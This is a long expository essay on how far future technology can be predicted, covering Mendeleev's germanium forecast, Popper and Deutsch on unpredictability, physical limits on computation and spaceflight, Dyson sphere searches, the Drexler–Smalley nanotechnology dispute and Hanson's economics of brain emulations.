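The Russian chemist Dmitri Mendeleev knew a good deal about one element before anyone discovered it. He had arranged the known elements by atomic weight, so that elements with similar properties fell into groups, and this left a gap between silicon and tin. In 1871 he predicted that an element would fill the gap, called it eka-silicon, and estimated its properties from its neighbours. There were four: silicon, with an atomic weight of 28, tin, with 118, and on either side of the gap, arsenic, with 75, and another missing element to which he had assigned 68. The average of these weights is just over 72.

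In 1886 the German chemist Clemens Winkler isolated a new element from a silver ore mined near Freiberg in Saxony and named it germanium.

| Property | Mendeleev's prediction, 1871 | Winkler's measurement, 1886–87 |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic weight | 72 | 72.32 |
| Density (g/cm³) | 5.5 | 5.47 |
| Specific heat (cal/g·°C) | 0.073 | 0.076 |
| Density of its oxide (g/cm³) | 4.7 | 4.70 |
| Boiling point of its chloride | a little below 100 °C | 86 °C |
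| Density of its chloride (g/cm³) | 1.9 | 1.89 |
| Boiling point of its ethyl compound | 160 °C | 160 °C |

Mendeleev made his predictions without knowing why his table worked, much as sailors used tide tables before Newton explained the tides. Nobody had yet discovered electrons or atomic nuclei. It was also hard to tell which gap in the table germanium filled. Winkler at first put it between antimony and bismuth, and Mendeleev guessed that it belonged between cadmium and mercury.

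In 1871 Mendeleev lacked some of what Winkler knew in 1886 with a sample of germanium in front of him. But Mendeleev had good reason to think the element's density would be near 5.5 rather than 2 or 12, and that is a prediction about future knowledge. A defender of Popper could answer that the prediction was only present knowledge, already implicit in the periodic table. In that case, much of what people will discover may be implicit in what they know now, and Popper's argument doesn't show how much.

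MacIntyre's version stands up better here, because he limited it to radically new concepts. Predicting germanium required no new concept, since chemists already knew what an element was. The table gave no indication of argon, which Lord Rayleigh and William Ramsay announced in 1894, or of the rest of its group of unreactive gases. Mendeleev found argon so hard to place that he suggested it was really a form of nitrogen with three atoms in each molecule. He also predicted several elements that do not exist, including two lighter than hydrogen.

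Mendeleev also had no way to predict what people would do with germanium. In December 1947, physicists at Bell Laboratories used a piece of it to make the first transistor. To foresee that in 1871, he would have needed a quantum theory of solids and some reason to want an electronic amplifier, at a time when there was no radio and Alexander Graham Bell had not yet patented the telephone.

### How much of history depends on discoveries

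Even if much future knowledge is unforeseeable, Popper's third step follows only for the parts of history that this knowledge would change. Gordon observed in the same Mises Wire essay that Popper and the Marxists could both be right, because people might be unable to foresee every important development and still know that capitalism was doomed. He said that the obvious Popperian reply fails, but he explained neither the reply nor why it fails. The reply is presumably that some discovery might rescue capitalism, and nobody can rule out a discovery they cannot imagine. This is a good reason to avoid certainty, but it does not make every outcome equally likely.

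In a 2004 paper, Eerik Lagerspetz defended Popper against some of his critics but argued that Popper's case is itself based on a weak form of historicism. One reason to think so is that Popper's argument requires knowledge to keep growing and shaping events, since otherwise there would be no surprises of the kind he has in mind. That is already a fairly bold forecast about the general course of history.

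The scope of Popper's argument matters to anyone who judges a science by its predictions. Rosenberg (1993), in *Scientific innovation and the limits of social scientific prediction*, held that additions to scientific knowledge must withstand tests of predictive success. By that standard, a social science that could predict nothing would not be producing knowledge, but one limited to conditional or approximate predictions could still pass.

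Other theorists have argued that the structure of societies makes them unpredictable, regardless of what anyone discovers. In *Social Emergence and Unpredictability*, Lohse (2024) examined three such arguments and rejected all of them as they stand. The sociologist Niklas Luhmann held that an organisation's response to a tax reform, for example, depends on internal structures that its past decisions have created, and that outsiders cannot know these structures in enough detail to predict the response. Lohse replied that researchers can interview staff, study documents and look for patterns that many organisations share. Although they won't learn exactly what a company will do on a given day, they can tell which outcomes are likely, and a prediction only needs to do that.

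A second argument appeals to chaos, in which tiny causes have huge effects. In November 1989, for example, an East German party spokesman improvised an answer at a press conference, and the Berlin Wall opened. Lohse found the story suggestive but thought it poor evidence of chaos in the mathematical sense. Social scientists have no uncontroversial example of that kind of chaos.

The third argument comes from the philosopher C. D. Broad, who claimed in 1925 that nobody could deduce the properties of a chemical compound even from complete knowledge of its elements. He suggested that the laws connecting the two were brute facts. Within two years, physicists had begun to explain chemical bonds with quantum mechanics. Lohse used this example to show that something may look unpredictable in principle only because of what people don't yet know.

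Quantum chemistry made chemistry more predictable, even though Broad failed to foresee it. Popper could have used the same episode to support his argument, which covers the surprises that new knowledge brings but omits the foresight it adds.

### Prediction and prophecy

The physicist David Deutsch, an admirer of Popper, gave a more modern form of the argument in an interview with Walker in *Against Bayesianism*. He considered someone in 1900 trying to forecast how people would produce energy. She would have left out nuclear power, because physicists had only just discovered radioactivity and nobody knew that it could be a source of energy. If someone had told her about nuclear power, she might have predicted that it would displace fossil fuels by mid-century and that there would be no global warming. She would still have been wrong, because she could not have known that an environmental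 movement would stigmatise nuclear energy.

The second half of this example, about the political reaction, is stronger than the first. By 1903 the physicists Ernest Rutherford and Frederick Soddy had estimated that radioactive change releases at least twenty thousand times as much energy as any chemical reaction. H. G. Wells put atomic power and atomic bombs into a novel in 1914. Nobody knew how to release the energy on demand until the 1930s, but people had known for about thirty years that it existed and roughly how much difference it would make. The political reaction was much harder to foresee, as the consequences of flight had been in 1850.

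Deutsch distinguishes prediction, which follows from good explanations, from prophecy, which claims to know what nobody can yet know. A good explanation is hard to vary while still accounting for what it is supposed to explain. In the interview with Walker, his example was Jules Verne's argument about the South Pole in *Twenty Thousand Leagues Under the Seas*. The book dates from about 1870, when nobody knew whether there was land or frozen sea at the pole. Icebergs come from glaciers, which form on land. Verne claimed that the far south had many more icebergs than the far north, so he concluded that there must be a continent there. Like Mendeleev, he correctly described a discovery before anyone had made it.

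Deutsch also told Walker that even the orbit of Mars is predictable only if nobody intervenes. People might one day learn how to move the planet and decide to. But our best explanations suggest that this would take extreme changes in the human condition, whereas people are already changing the atmosphere. Nobody can be sure which parts of the future will be affected by new knowledge, but some are clearly more exposed than others.

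It can be hard to tell a good explanation from a bad one before the event. Deutsch praised *Will the Soviet Union Survive Until 1984?*, by the dissident Andrei Amalrik, for explaining why the Soviet system could not last. The Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, fairly close to Amalrik's date, but without the war with China that he expected to bring it down. A large part of his explanation was therefore false.

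Deutsch is also stricter than most forecasters about probability. He accepts a numerical probability when it comes from a good explanation, as it does for the chance that a rock from the asteroid belt will hit the Earth. But he told Walker that nobody knows the chance of an impact from further out, and he rejected the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of a one-in-six chance of existential catastrophe in the next hundred years. If he is right, few forecasts about technology should be given a precise probability. They may not need one, since a person can have good reason to think humans are less likely to interfere with the orbit of Mars than with the atmosphere without putting a number on either.

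Deutsch said that in a society that keeps learning, "the future is opaque". This is an exaggeration, since he himself predicts that human knowledge will affect the atmosphere more in future than it does now. He also holds that people can understand anything that has an explanation, so he expects future technology to be comprehensible even though it is unpredictable.

### Uses that nobody can list

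Popper's forecaster does not know what people will discover. The biologist Stuart Kauffman, with Giuseppe Longo and Maël Montévil, argued in *No Entailing Laws, but Enablement in the Evolution of the Biosphere* (2012) that she cannot even list the possibilities. One of their examples is the swim bladder, a gas-filled sac that lets a fish hover at a given depth. It probably evolved from the lungs of early fish, some of which held a mixture of air and water. Swim bladders then made it possible for a worm or a bacterium to evolve to live inside them, but did not cause it to do so. They called this relation enablement.

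Kauffman and his colleagues held that biologists cannot know from the start what matters in evolution, as a physicist can when predicting a pendulum, because it includes functions that don't exist yet and nobody can list them all beforehand. They compared this to listing the uses of a screwdriver. It can drive a screw, open a tin of paint, wedge a door or, tied to a stick, spear a fish, and no rule generates its other uses.

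Kauffman makes the same argument about technology. He tells a story about engineers designing an early tractor, whose engine was so heavy that it broke every frame they mounted it on. Eventually one of them noticed that the engine block was rigid enough to serve as the frame, though nobody had made it rigid for that purpose.

If this is right, it causes trouble for ordinary probability. A probability distribution starts from a set of possible outcomes (the sample space) and divides a total probability of 1 among them. A thousand tosses of a coin have $2^{1000}$ possible outcomes, roughly 1 followed by 301 zeros. Nobody could observe more than a tiny fraction of them, but anyone can specify exactly what they are, so for a fair coin each gets a probability of $1/2^{1000}$. If nobody can say what the outcomes are, there is nothing to divide the total among. A forecaster can't even treat the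 outcomes as equally likely, because she doesn't know which ones to include. This threatens prediction more directly than Popper's argument does, because predicting means assigning probabilities.

Fortunately, forecasters don't have to list every possibility in detail. They can ask whether, within twenty years, someone will sell a battery that stores twice as much energy per kilogram as today's best. There are only two answers, and together they cover everything. They can also list the uses of a new material that they can think of, and add "something else" at the end:

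$$P(A) + P(B) + P(\text{something else}) = 1$$

Kauffman's argument stops them from breaking "something else" down completely, but it doesn't stop them from judging how large it is.

There is even a method for estimating it in some cases. I. J. Good, the statistician who predicted the intelligence explosion, published it in 1953, building on an idea of Alan Turing's. Suppose a naturalist traps 1,000 moths, of which 40 are the only specimen of their species in the traps. The chance that the next moth will belong to a species she hasn't caught yet is approximately

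$$\frac{\text{species caught exactly once}}{\text{moths caught}} = \frac{40}{1000} = 4\%$$

She doesn't need to know what the missing species are.

This works only if the next moth comes from the same population as the others. Kauffman could fairly object that evolution and technology change the population, because every novelty makes others possible. The change may be small over a few years, but if the question is what people will do all day a century from now, "something else" could have most of the probability, and Good's formula would not show this.

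The problem affects questions about physical quantities much less. No use of a thing can depend on properties it doesn't have. In 1871, fifteen years before anyone had seen germanium, Mendeleev could not have listed its uses, but he could have ruled out any that required a solid lump of it to float on water.

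## What physics says about technologies not yet built

Engineers can reason about machines that nobody has built, much as Mendeleev could reason about the uses of germanium before it was discovered. Energy is conserved and signals travel no faster than light, so a superintelligence would have to work within the same laws as a human engineer. If so, people already know something about every future technology, including those that much more intelligent minds will design.

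People can design something that known physics allows, which shows that future engineers could do at least that much. They can also use known physics to show what no engineer will ever do.

### Designing what nobody can yet build

The American engineer K. Eric Drexler popularised the term exploratory engineering for working out from known physics what people could build with tools that do not yet exist. In a passage from his book *Radical Abundance* (2013), quoted in Overcoming Bias' *My Critique Of Drexler*, he describes the subject as "the timeless implications of known physical law". According to LessWrong's *exploratory engineering*, exploratory design leads to an understanding of what a future manufacturing process could produce, rather than to a product as ordinary design does.

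Drexler's usual example is spaceflight. In 1903 the Russian schoolteacher Konstantin Tsiolkovsky published an equation for the speed that a rocket can reach. A rocket of mass $m$ moves forward by throwing exhaust backward at some speed $v_e$. When it throws out a small mass $dm$, the forward momentum it gains equals the backward momentum of the exhaust, so its speed rises by $v_e\,dm/m$. Adding up these small gains, from the full mass $m_0$ to the empty mass $m_1$, gives

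$$\Delta v = v_e \ln\frac{m_0}{m_1}$$

A satellite in low orbit moves at about 7.8 km/s. Gravity and air resistance cost the rocket some speed on the way up, so it needs about 9.4 km/s in all. Liquid hydrogen burning with liquid oxygen, which Tsiolkovsky proposed as a fuel, gives an exhaust speed of about 4.4 km/s. Therefore

$$\frac{m_0}{m_1} = e^{9.4/4.4} \approx 8.5$$

The rocket must weigh 8.5 times as much on the launch pad as it does with empty tanks, so about 88 percent of its starting weight is propellant. A superintelligence launching a hydrogen rocket would face the same ratio.

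Nobody in 1903 could have built such a rocket. James Dewar had first liquefied hydrogen only five years earlier. In a passage reprinted in Futurismic's *Predicting future technologies with Eric Drexler* (2009), Drexler says that engineers of the early twentieth century lacked a way to manufacture large aerospace vehicles. But they understood the physics of rockets well and could estimate the strength and weight of large aluminium structures with reasonable accuracy. Those who studied the matter were therefore confident that a multistage rocket, which drops its empty tanks as it climbs, could reach orbit. A multistage rocket carried Sputnik into orbit in 1957.

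Some ways of reaching orbit would need a lower ratio than 8.5. An engine with twice the exhaust speed would need a ratio of only 2.9, and a vehicle climbing a cable into space would not need to throw out any propellant. An engineer in 1903 couldn't have known which methods people would eventually find. But she could have known that a rocket with a ratio of 8.5 could reach orbit, and discovering a better method would not have made her wrong. Exploratory engineering gives lower bounds of this kind on what future technology can do.

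An exploratory engineer doesn't have to find the best design, so she can leave wide margins for what she doesn't know. If she is unsure whether a strut will bear 100 tonnes or 200, she designs as if it will bear only 100. Drexler devoted an appendix of *Nanosystems* (1992) to the method. In it, he considered how well a product would perform separately from whether anyone could manufacture it.

Showing that physics allows a technology does not show that anyone will build it. Astronauts walked on the Moon between 1969 and 1972, and then nobody did for more than half a century. Engineers had shown that they could do it, but governments were no longer willing to pay.

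### Limits that apply to every builder

In the 1998 exchange about Vinge's essay, Michael Nielsen named several things that even a dominant machine could not do, including sending a signal faster than light. If special relativity is right, anyone who could do that could also send a signal into the past, and physicists have no evidence that either is possible.

The speed of light already limits communication on Earth. A straight line through the Earth from London to Sydney is about 12,400 kilometres long, so no message can make the journey in less than 41 milliseconds. Messages through today's cables take roughly three times as long, so no future technology could deliver them ten times faster. However intelligent it was, a mind with one half on Earth and the other on Mars would have to wait at least three minutes for a signal to pass between them.

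Nielsen's second example was a machine that copies unknown quantum states. A quantum bit can be in the state $|0\rangle$, the state $|1\rangle$, or a combination of the two. Suppose a machine correctly turns $|0\rangle$ into $|0\rangle|0\rangle$ and $|1\rangle$ into $|1\rangle|1\rangle$. Under quantum mechanics, it must act on each part of a combination separately. Leaving out constant factors, it therefore turns $|0\rangle + |1\rangle$ into

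$$|0\rangle|0\rangle + |1\rangle|1\rangle$$

But two true copies would be

$$(|0\rangle + |1\rangle)(|0\rangle + |1\rangle) = |0\rangle|0\rangle + |0\rangle|1\rangle + |1\rangle|0\rangle + |1\rangle|1\rangle$$

These are different states, so the machine fails. Two groups of researchers noticed this in 1982, though it follows from facts physicists had known since the 1920s. Nielsen's point was that people can discover limits on future technology without discovering any new physics. The episode also shows that experts can overlook a simple consequence of their own theory for half a century, which should make forecasters cautious.

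Nielsen also mentioned problems that are provably hard to compute. One is Succinct Circuit Value, the problem of finding the output of an enormous circuit from a short description of its wiring. A description of a few pages can specify a circuit with $2^{400}$ gates, or about $10^{120}$. The physicist Seth Lloyd estimated in *Computational capacity of the universe* that the universe can have performed at most about that many operations since it began, so evaluating the circuit gate by gate is hopeless.

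Mathematicians have proved that no efficient shortcut works in every case for an ordinary computer that follows fixed steps. Nielsen seems to be mistaken in saying that the proof also covers quantum computers. Most experts expect the problem to be hard for quantum computers too, but nobody has even ruled out an efficient method that uses random numbers.

Vinge had once suggested that a posthuman world might attain any goal that a human could state and that had an objective measure of success. In his reply, he accepted that Nielsen had found clear goals that are unattainable.

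### How much a computer can do

In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, found the least heat that a computer must give off when it erases information. Suppose a memory cell is equally likely to hold 0 or 1, and the computer resets it to 0. Before the reset the cell could be in either of two states, and afterwards it can be in only one. Physicists measure the number of available states $W$ by the entropy, $S = k_B \ln W$, where $k_B$ is Boltzmann's constant. The entropy of the cell has therefore fallen by $k_B \ln 2$. By the second law of thermodynamics, total entropy cannot fall, so the surroundings must gain at least as much as the cell has lost. They gain it as heat, and the least amount of heat is the temperature times the change in entropy. At 300 K, roughly room temperature, this is

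$$k_B T \ln 2 = 1.38 \times 10^{-23} \times 300 \times 0.693 \approx 2.9 \times 10^{-21}\ \text{joules}$$

In 2012 Antoine Bérut and colleagues tested this with a tiny glass bead that recorded a bit by sitting in one of two laser traps. When they erased the bit slowly, the heat released approached Landauer's figure.

A limit like this is easy to overstate. Lloyd's *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000) recounts that John von Neumann speculated in the 1950s that every logical operation must give off this much heat. Landauer showed that only operations that lose information must do so. Swapping 0 and 1 loses nothing, because a second swap restores the original. In 1973 Charles Bennett, also at IBM, showed that a computer could in principle carry out any computation using only reversible steps. A forecaster who relied on von Neumann's version would have wrongly ruled out such computers.

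Lloyd's own limit concerns speed. In quantum mechanics, a system with average energy $E$ needs a time of at least $\pi\hbar/2E$ to change from one state to another that is fully distinguishable from it, where $\hbar$ is Planck's reduced constant. Each logical operation requires such a change, so a computer can perform at most $2E/\pi\hbar$ operations per second. The total energy of one kilogram of matter is $mc^2$, about $9 \times 10^{16}$ joules, which gives

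$$\frac{2 \times 8.99 \times 10^{16}}{\pi \times 1.05 \times 10^{-34}} \approx 5.4 \times 10^{50}\ \text{operations per second}$$

The design makes no difference to the total. If an engineer divides the energy among a thousand processors, each runs a thousand times slower.

This limit is arguably too high to be useful to a forecaster. A data-centre chip of the early 2020s performs around $10^{15}$ arithmetic operations per second. Even if each one counts as a thousand logical operations, Lloyd's limit is more than $10^{32}$ times higher. A one-kilogram computer could reach it only by using its entire mass as energy for computation, and its interior would then resemble a small thermonuclear explosion. Lloyd warned that engineers might never reach such limits, however ingenious they became.

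The limit therefore hardly helps us predict what computers will be like in 2050. It is more useful for working out what a civilisation could do in a million years, or for checking a story in which a superintelligence simulates every possible world.

Physical limits are at least more durable than trends. Lloyd called Moore's law, the regular doubling of computing power, "a law of human ingenuity, not of nature". In 2000 he calculated that if it continued for two more decades, computers would process information at the scale of single atoms, though he expected it to break down at some point. Conventional chips had not reached that scale by 2020, but the limits he derived have not changed.

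### Looking for builders nobody has met

Astronomers have used physics to predict what the technology of unknown beings would look like. In 1960 the physicist Freeman Dyson suggested that an advanced civilisation might surround its star with a swarm of objects, now called a Dyson sphere, that collects nearly all the star's light. Whatever the builders do with the energy, it ends up as heat. Unless they get rid of that heat, the sphere grows hotter until it radiates as much power as it takes in.

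The Sun emits $3.83 \times 10^{26}$ watts. Spread over a sphere with the radius of the Earth's orbit, this comes to about 1,361 watts per square metre. A perfectly black surface at temperature $T$ radiates $\sigma T^4$ watts per square metre, where $\sigma = 5.67 \times 10^{-8}$, so if the shell radiates only from its outer side,

$$T = \left(\frac{1361}{5.67 \times 10^{-8}}\right)^{1/4} \approx 394\ \text{K}$$

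A surface at this temperature, about 121 °C, glows most strongly in the infrared, at a wavelength of about 7 micrometres, whereas the Sun is brightest in visible light. Astronomers can therefore look for stars that are too dim in visible light and too bright in the infrared, without knowing anything about the builders' bodies or motives.

The prediction depends on assumptions about what the builders do. A shell twice as far out would settle at about 279 K, and a civilisation could beam its waste heat away from us. But no civilisation can use the power of a star for billions of years and make the energy disappear.

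In 2024 Matías Suazo and colleagues in Project Hephaistos reported a search of about five million stars for partial or complete Dyson spheres. Seven red dwarf stars had more infrared light than the team could readily explain. Later that year Tongtian Ren, Michael Garrett and Andrew Siemion found radio sources close to three of them. They argued that the extra infrared from these three probably came from distant, dusty galaxies behind the stars, and they suspected the same of the other four. Their sharper radio images of one candidate, published in 2025, showed a galaxy with an active black hole at its centre.

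These results leave no good evidence of a Dyson sphere. The search was still informative, because a nearly complete sphere around any of those stars should have stood out, unless its builders hid the heat or the sphere was too faint for the surveys. Astronomers could run such a test only because at least some things about minds greater than ours are predictable.

Predicting whether anyone would want a Dyson sphere is much harder. Jacob Haqq-Misra and colleagues (2025) worked out ten scenarios for the Earth's technology a thousand years from now, and used chemistry and physics to determine how each would look through a telescope at another star. Technology kept growing in four of the scenarios, but only one had growth fast enough that it might lead to expansion between the stars. In three scenarios, the light from the Earth's atmosphere was indistinguishable from that of the planet before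 farming, even though the inhabitants had extensive technology. The team could not use chemistry and physics to predict which scenario to expect.

### When the physics is incomplete

All these predictions assume that physicists have the relevant laws right. In 1862 William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, calculated how long the Sun could have shone. The best source of heat he knew of was gravity, which releases energy as matter falls together. For a body with the Sun's mass and radius, this energy would last roughly 30 million years at the present brightness. Kelvin allowed for uncertainty and concluded that the Sun had probably not lit the Earth for 100 million years, and almost certainly not for 500 million.

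Kelvin said in 1862 that the Sun could not last many million years more unless there were "sources now unknown to us". Nuclear fusion, which nobody suspected at the time, is such a source. It has kept the Sun shining for about 4.6 billion years.

Kelvin had relied on the conservation of energy, which physicists still accept, and on an incomplete list of energy sources. Any limit that depends on such a list can be wrong if a source is missing. Lloyd's limit avoids this problem because $mc^2$ is all the energy a kilogram contains, from every source known or unknown. The same reasoning gives the Sun a maximum lifetime of about 15 trillion years at its present brightness. The discovery of fusion does not change that figure, but the figure is more than three thousand times the Sun's actual age. Forecasters often face this trade-off, since the limits they can trust most tend to be the furthest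 from what happens in practice.

New physics is less likely to overturn lower bounds. Einstein replaced Newton's mechanics in 1905, two years after Tsiolkovsky used it, but the two theories differ by only about one part in a billion at the speed of a rocket going into orbit. A new theory has to agree with the old one wherever experiments have confirmed the old one. It may reveal better ways to reach orbit, but hydrogen rockets will still work.

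Future physicists might find a way to exceed the speed of light, but relativity has passed a century of tests, which is a good reason to think this unlikely.

### The dispute over molecular manufacturing

Drexler has mainly applied exploratory engineering to a problem that tests the method harder than rockets did. He proposes factories in which tiny machines assemble products by moving reactive molecules into exact positions, a process called mechanosynthesis. According to Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that investigated the idea, *Nanosystems* envisages machines that position molecules to within about 0.1 nanometres, roughly the width of an atom, and perform more than a million operations per second. Drexler told Open Philanthropy that he does not claim such machines could make every possible object.

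Part of the case is simple mechanics. A robot arm one metre long might make one movement per second. An arm a millionth of that length, moving at the same speed, has a millionth of the distance to cover, so it can make a million movements per second. The chemistry is much less simple, and Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for discovering a new form of carbon, thought it would make the idea unworkable.

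In 2001 Smalley argued that an assembler would need many "fingers" to control all the atoms in a reaction. He said the fingers would be too fat to fit and too sticky to let go of what they held. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) introduced and printed the letters he and Drexler exchanged in 2003. Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers. Enzymes and ribosomes, the molecular machines in living cells, guide reactions precisely without them.

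Smalley then asked whether Drexler's machines would contain enzymes. If so, he argued, they would need water, and nothing that works in water can make a crystal of silicon or a piece of steel. Drexler answered that his factories would use conveyors and positioning devices instead of enzymes. He said that holding the molecules in place would make the intended reaction happen and prevent most others. Smalley replied that pushing two molecules together would certainly cause a reaction, but usually the wrong one, and that the reactions that would work reliably were likely to make "a very, very short list".

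Smalley didn't show that molecular manufacturing is impossible. His claim that enzymes work only in water was too strong, since chemists had already made some work in organic solvents in the 1980s. But his doubt about the number of usable reactions was reasonable. Drexler could answer it only with calculations, and finding out how many reactions are usable would require experiments.

A National Research Council committee reviewing American nanotechnology research came to much the same view. In *Molecular Self-Assembly* (2006), the committee compared Drexler's work to Tsiolkovsky's 1903 paper and acknowledged that his arguments use accepted scientific knowledge, but concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict the error rates, speed or efficiency of such factories. Drexler later described the assessment as favourable in an essay for the Oxford Martin School, and said that the greatest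 remaining challenges weren't technical or scientific. His reading is generous, since the report called for experimental demonstrations.

If one step in a million goes wrong, an object that takes a million steps to build will be perfect only about 37 percent of the time, and an object that takes a billion steps will almost never be. A factory would therefore need to detect or tolerate errors. Drexler proposed ways to do this, but nobody has tested them in a working system.

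The physicist Richard Jones, in Soft Machines' *Molecular nanotechnology, Drexler and Nanosystems*, judged that Drexler's book *Nanosystems* contains no obvious errors and breaks no obvious physical law. But he complained that Drexler had left many vital components as "black boxes", with a function but no worked-out design. He also thought that enthusiasts underestimated how much strong surface forces and the constant jostling of molecules would disturb nanoscale machinery. This is a problem for the method as well as the book, because wide margins protect a design against uncertainties the engineer has allowed for but may not protect it against an effect she has left out.

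When Jones wrote, around 2004, his fellow physicist Philip Moriarty commented that nobody had demonstrated even one mechanosynthetic step of the kind Drexler described. That may have changed with *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM* (Cowie, Deimert and colleagues, 2026), which reports building carbon structures on silicon with a scanning tunnelling microscope, an instrument that can image single atoms. According to a summary in MNT Weekly Delta (2026), an online digest, the team used specially made molecules to deliver carbon atoms in pairs to chosen sites. They placed pairs in patterns and joined them one after another into short chains.

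The work is a preprint and has not yet been peer reviewed. If it holds up, it shows that mechanical positioning can form chosen carbon bonds. Smalley allowed that a few reactions might work, and this would be one of them, but it doesn't show that many others would work too. It is also very far from a factory that performs a million operations per second and can build a copy of itself.

Even people who accept the physics disagree about the route. Jones noted that Drexler favoured starting with soft materials like those in living cells, while Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle preferred to build hard, diamond-like structures directly. Freitas is a co-author of the 2026 experiment. The softer route has also advanced. David Baker shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for designing new proteins by computer. Nobody has yet used either route to build the kind of factory Drexler described.

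Estimates of timing have varied even more. Jones quoted the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, an advocacy group, as saying that a working fabricator was plausible within a decade. He thought this highly implausible, and the decade passed without one. Robin Hanson, in his critique on Overcoming Bias, was sure that Drexler was right about what physical law allows, but guessed that people had come only 10 to 30 percent of the way since 1986 and had one to three centuries to go. He also saw no argument in Drexler's work for expecting the technology to arrive suddenly. A finished factory might work very fast, but that doesn't mean people will invent it quickly.

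## Economics and game theory applied to minds unlike ours

Jacob Haqq-Misra and his colleagues could not use physics to decide which of their ten future Earths to expect, because that depends on what the inhabitants want and how they compete for it. Economists and game theorists study these questions in humans, and some think their tools would also work on minds very different from ours.

### Why the tools might carry over

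Economists start from the fact that resources are limited, so everyone has to choose among them and compete with others who want the same things. None of this is specific to humans. In 1962 the economist Gary Becker pointed out that even people who spend their money at random will, on average, buy less of something when its price rises. He needed no theory of their motives, because the result follows from their limited budgets. Suppose shoppers with $100 each divide it at random between bread and everything else, spending an average of $50 on bread. They will buy an average of 25 loaves if bread is $2 a loaf, and 12.5 if it is $4.

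In the 1970s John Kagel, Raymond Battalio and colleagues tested the economic theory of consumer choice on rats. The rats could press levers for root beer or a sweet cocktail mixer. When the experimenters changed how much of each drink a press delivered, the rats shifted towards the one that had become easier to get.

Other parts of economics, such as how much people save or how many children they have, depend much more on human nature, so a forecaster has to know which kind of result she is using. Hanson, in *The Economics of Science Fiction*, complained that writers about the future often combine reasonable physics with "laughable economic assumptions". He thought professional economists have the opposite fault, because when they look more than a few years ahead, they usually ignore specific technologies and assume the economy will work much as it does today.

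### The price of a copied worker

Robin Hanson's main attempt to do better concerns whole-brain emulation, a computer model of a particular human brain that is detailed enough to think and act as that person would. In *If Uploads Come First* (1994), Hanson argued that engineers might build one before they understood intelligence. A programmer who knows the language a piece of software is written in can move it to a new machine without knowing how it works. Similarly, engineers who could model each small part of a brain and record how the parts connect could copy the whole brain without understanding it.

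Emulated workers are a convenient case for an economist because they begin with human abilities and motives, and the main difference is the cost of making another worker. A new human takes about twenty years to raise and educate, whereas a copy of a trained emulation can start work at once.

Hanson's example is an emulated contract lawyer. Someone offers to pay for a copy of her, and she agrees if she thinks the copy would find its life worth living. The copy could even borrow the money for its own computer and repay it from a lawyer's wages. As long as wages are high enough for that, she has no reason to stop at one copy. Each copy adds to the supply of lawyers and pushes their wages down, until they are near the lowest that any capable emulated lawyer will accept. By then, a large fraction of all contract lawyers could be copies of her.

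If some capable emulations will work for bare subsistence, wages fall to the cost of the computer that runs them. Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, derived the yearly figure:

$$w = (i + d)\,P$$

Here $P$ is the price of the computer, $i$ is the interest rate, and $d$ is the rate at which computer prices fall. Suppose the computer costs $25,000, its price drops by 30 percent a year, and the interest rate is 10 percent. Someone who buys it now and sells it in a year loses $7,500 on the price and $2,500 in interest, so a year's use costs $10,000, leaving aside electricity and cooling. If lawyers earned $60,000, anyone could borrow the money, install a copy and make $50,000 a year. People would keep doing this until the wage came down to about $10,000. After that it would follow the price of hardware, and ten years later it would be

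$$\$10{,}000 \times 0.7^{10} \approx \$280$$

An emulation could live on this, because the computer is its food and housing. A human lawyer could not.

The result rests on several assumptions, and most of them could fail without making the whole analysis useless.

| Assumption | What happens if it fails |
|---|---|
| Emulations do the job as well as people | Wages hold up, and may rise, in jobs that only humans can do |
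| Anyone can copy a trained mind cheaply | Whoever controls the copies can charge more, as software companies do |
| At least a few capable minds will accept the wage | Wages stop falling at the lowest pay that any capable mind accepts |
| Factories can build computers as fast as employers want them | Wages stay above the cost of hardware until supply catches up |
| Computers keep getting cheaper | Wages level off when computer prices do |
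| Nobody can suppress competition | A government or a cartel can keep wages up by limiting copies |

The third assumption sounds the least plausible, since few people today would work for subsistence, but Hanson's argument needs only a few. If a thousand emulated lawyers refuse and two accept, those two can supply all the copies, and competition selects for the values they hold. The last assumption is easier to doubt. Hanson thought a ban in one country would only cause a delay, because another country would go ahead. But the assumption could fail completely under a singleton, a single decision-making power strong enough to prevent rivals and suspend competition.

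The wage also depends on the interest rate. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, Hanson expected interest rates in a very fast-growing economy to be about as high as its growth rate. At an interest rate of 100 percent a year, the computer in the example, by then priced at about $700, would cost about $920 a year to use instead of $280. The wage would be about three times as high, but it would still fall by 30 percent a year.

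What happens to humans depends largely on what they own. People who own land or companies that make computers would see their wealth grow about as fast as the economy, while people who live on their wages could be ruined. Hanson told Gizmodo that humans without such assets "may or may not get charity". The economist Bryan Caplan, who often disagrees with Hanson, reported in Econlib that they had nearly agreed that intelligent machines would earn only their subsistence and humans would live well above it. That is true of the average human, but it may not be true of those who own no land or shares.

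### How fast the economy would grow

Hanson's model also gives a growth rate. Let $a$ be the growth rate of general technology, $h$ that of the human population, and $p$ the rate at which computer prices fall. The weights $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ measure how much labour, ordinary capital and computers each contribute to output. Then

$$\text{growth} = \frac{a + \alpha h + \gamma p}{1 - \beta - \gamma}$$

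Hanson set $\alpha = 0.25$, $\beta = 0.5$ and $\gamma = 0.02$, with technology growing by 1 percent a year, population by 1.5 percent, and computer prices halving every two years, which is a continuous fall of 34.7 percent a year. The formula gives 4.3 percent growth, roughly what the world economy was used to. When computers can do everything that workers do, labour's weight passes to them, so $\alpha$ becomes 0 and $\gamma$ becomes 0.27:

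$$\frac{1 + 0.27 \times 34.7}{1 - 0.5 - 0.27} \approx 45\ \text{percent}$$

Output would double every 18 months instead of every 16 years. If people still insisted that humans provide some services, and those jobs kept a fifth of labour's old weight, output would double every 27 months.

The direction of this change is much easier to believe than its size. Hanson tried a variant in which technology improves with experience instead of at a fixed rate. Moving less than 4 percent of labour's weight to computers cut the doubling time from 16 years to 13 months, while moving 4 percent made growth accelerate without limit. Nobody can measure an economy finely enough to tell these two cases apart.

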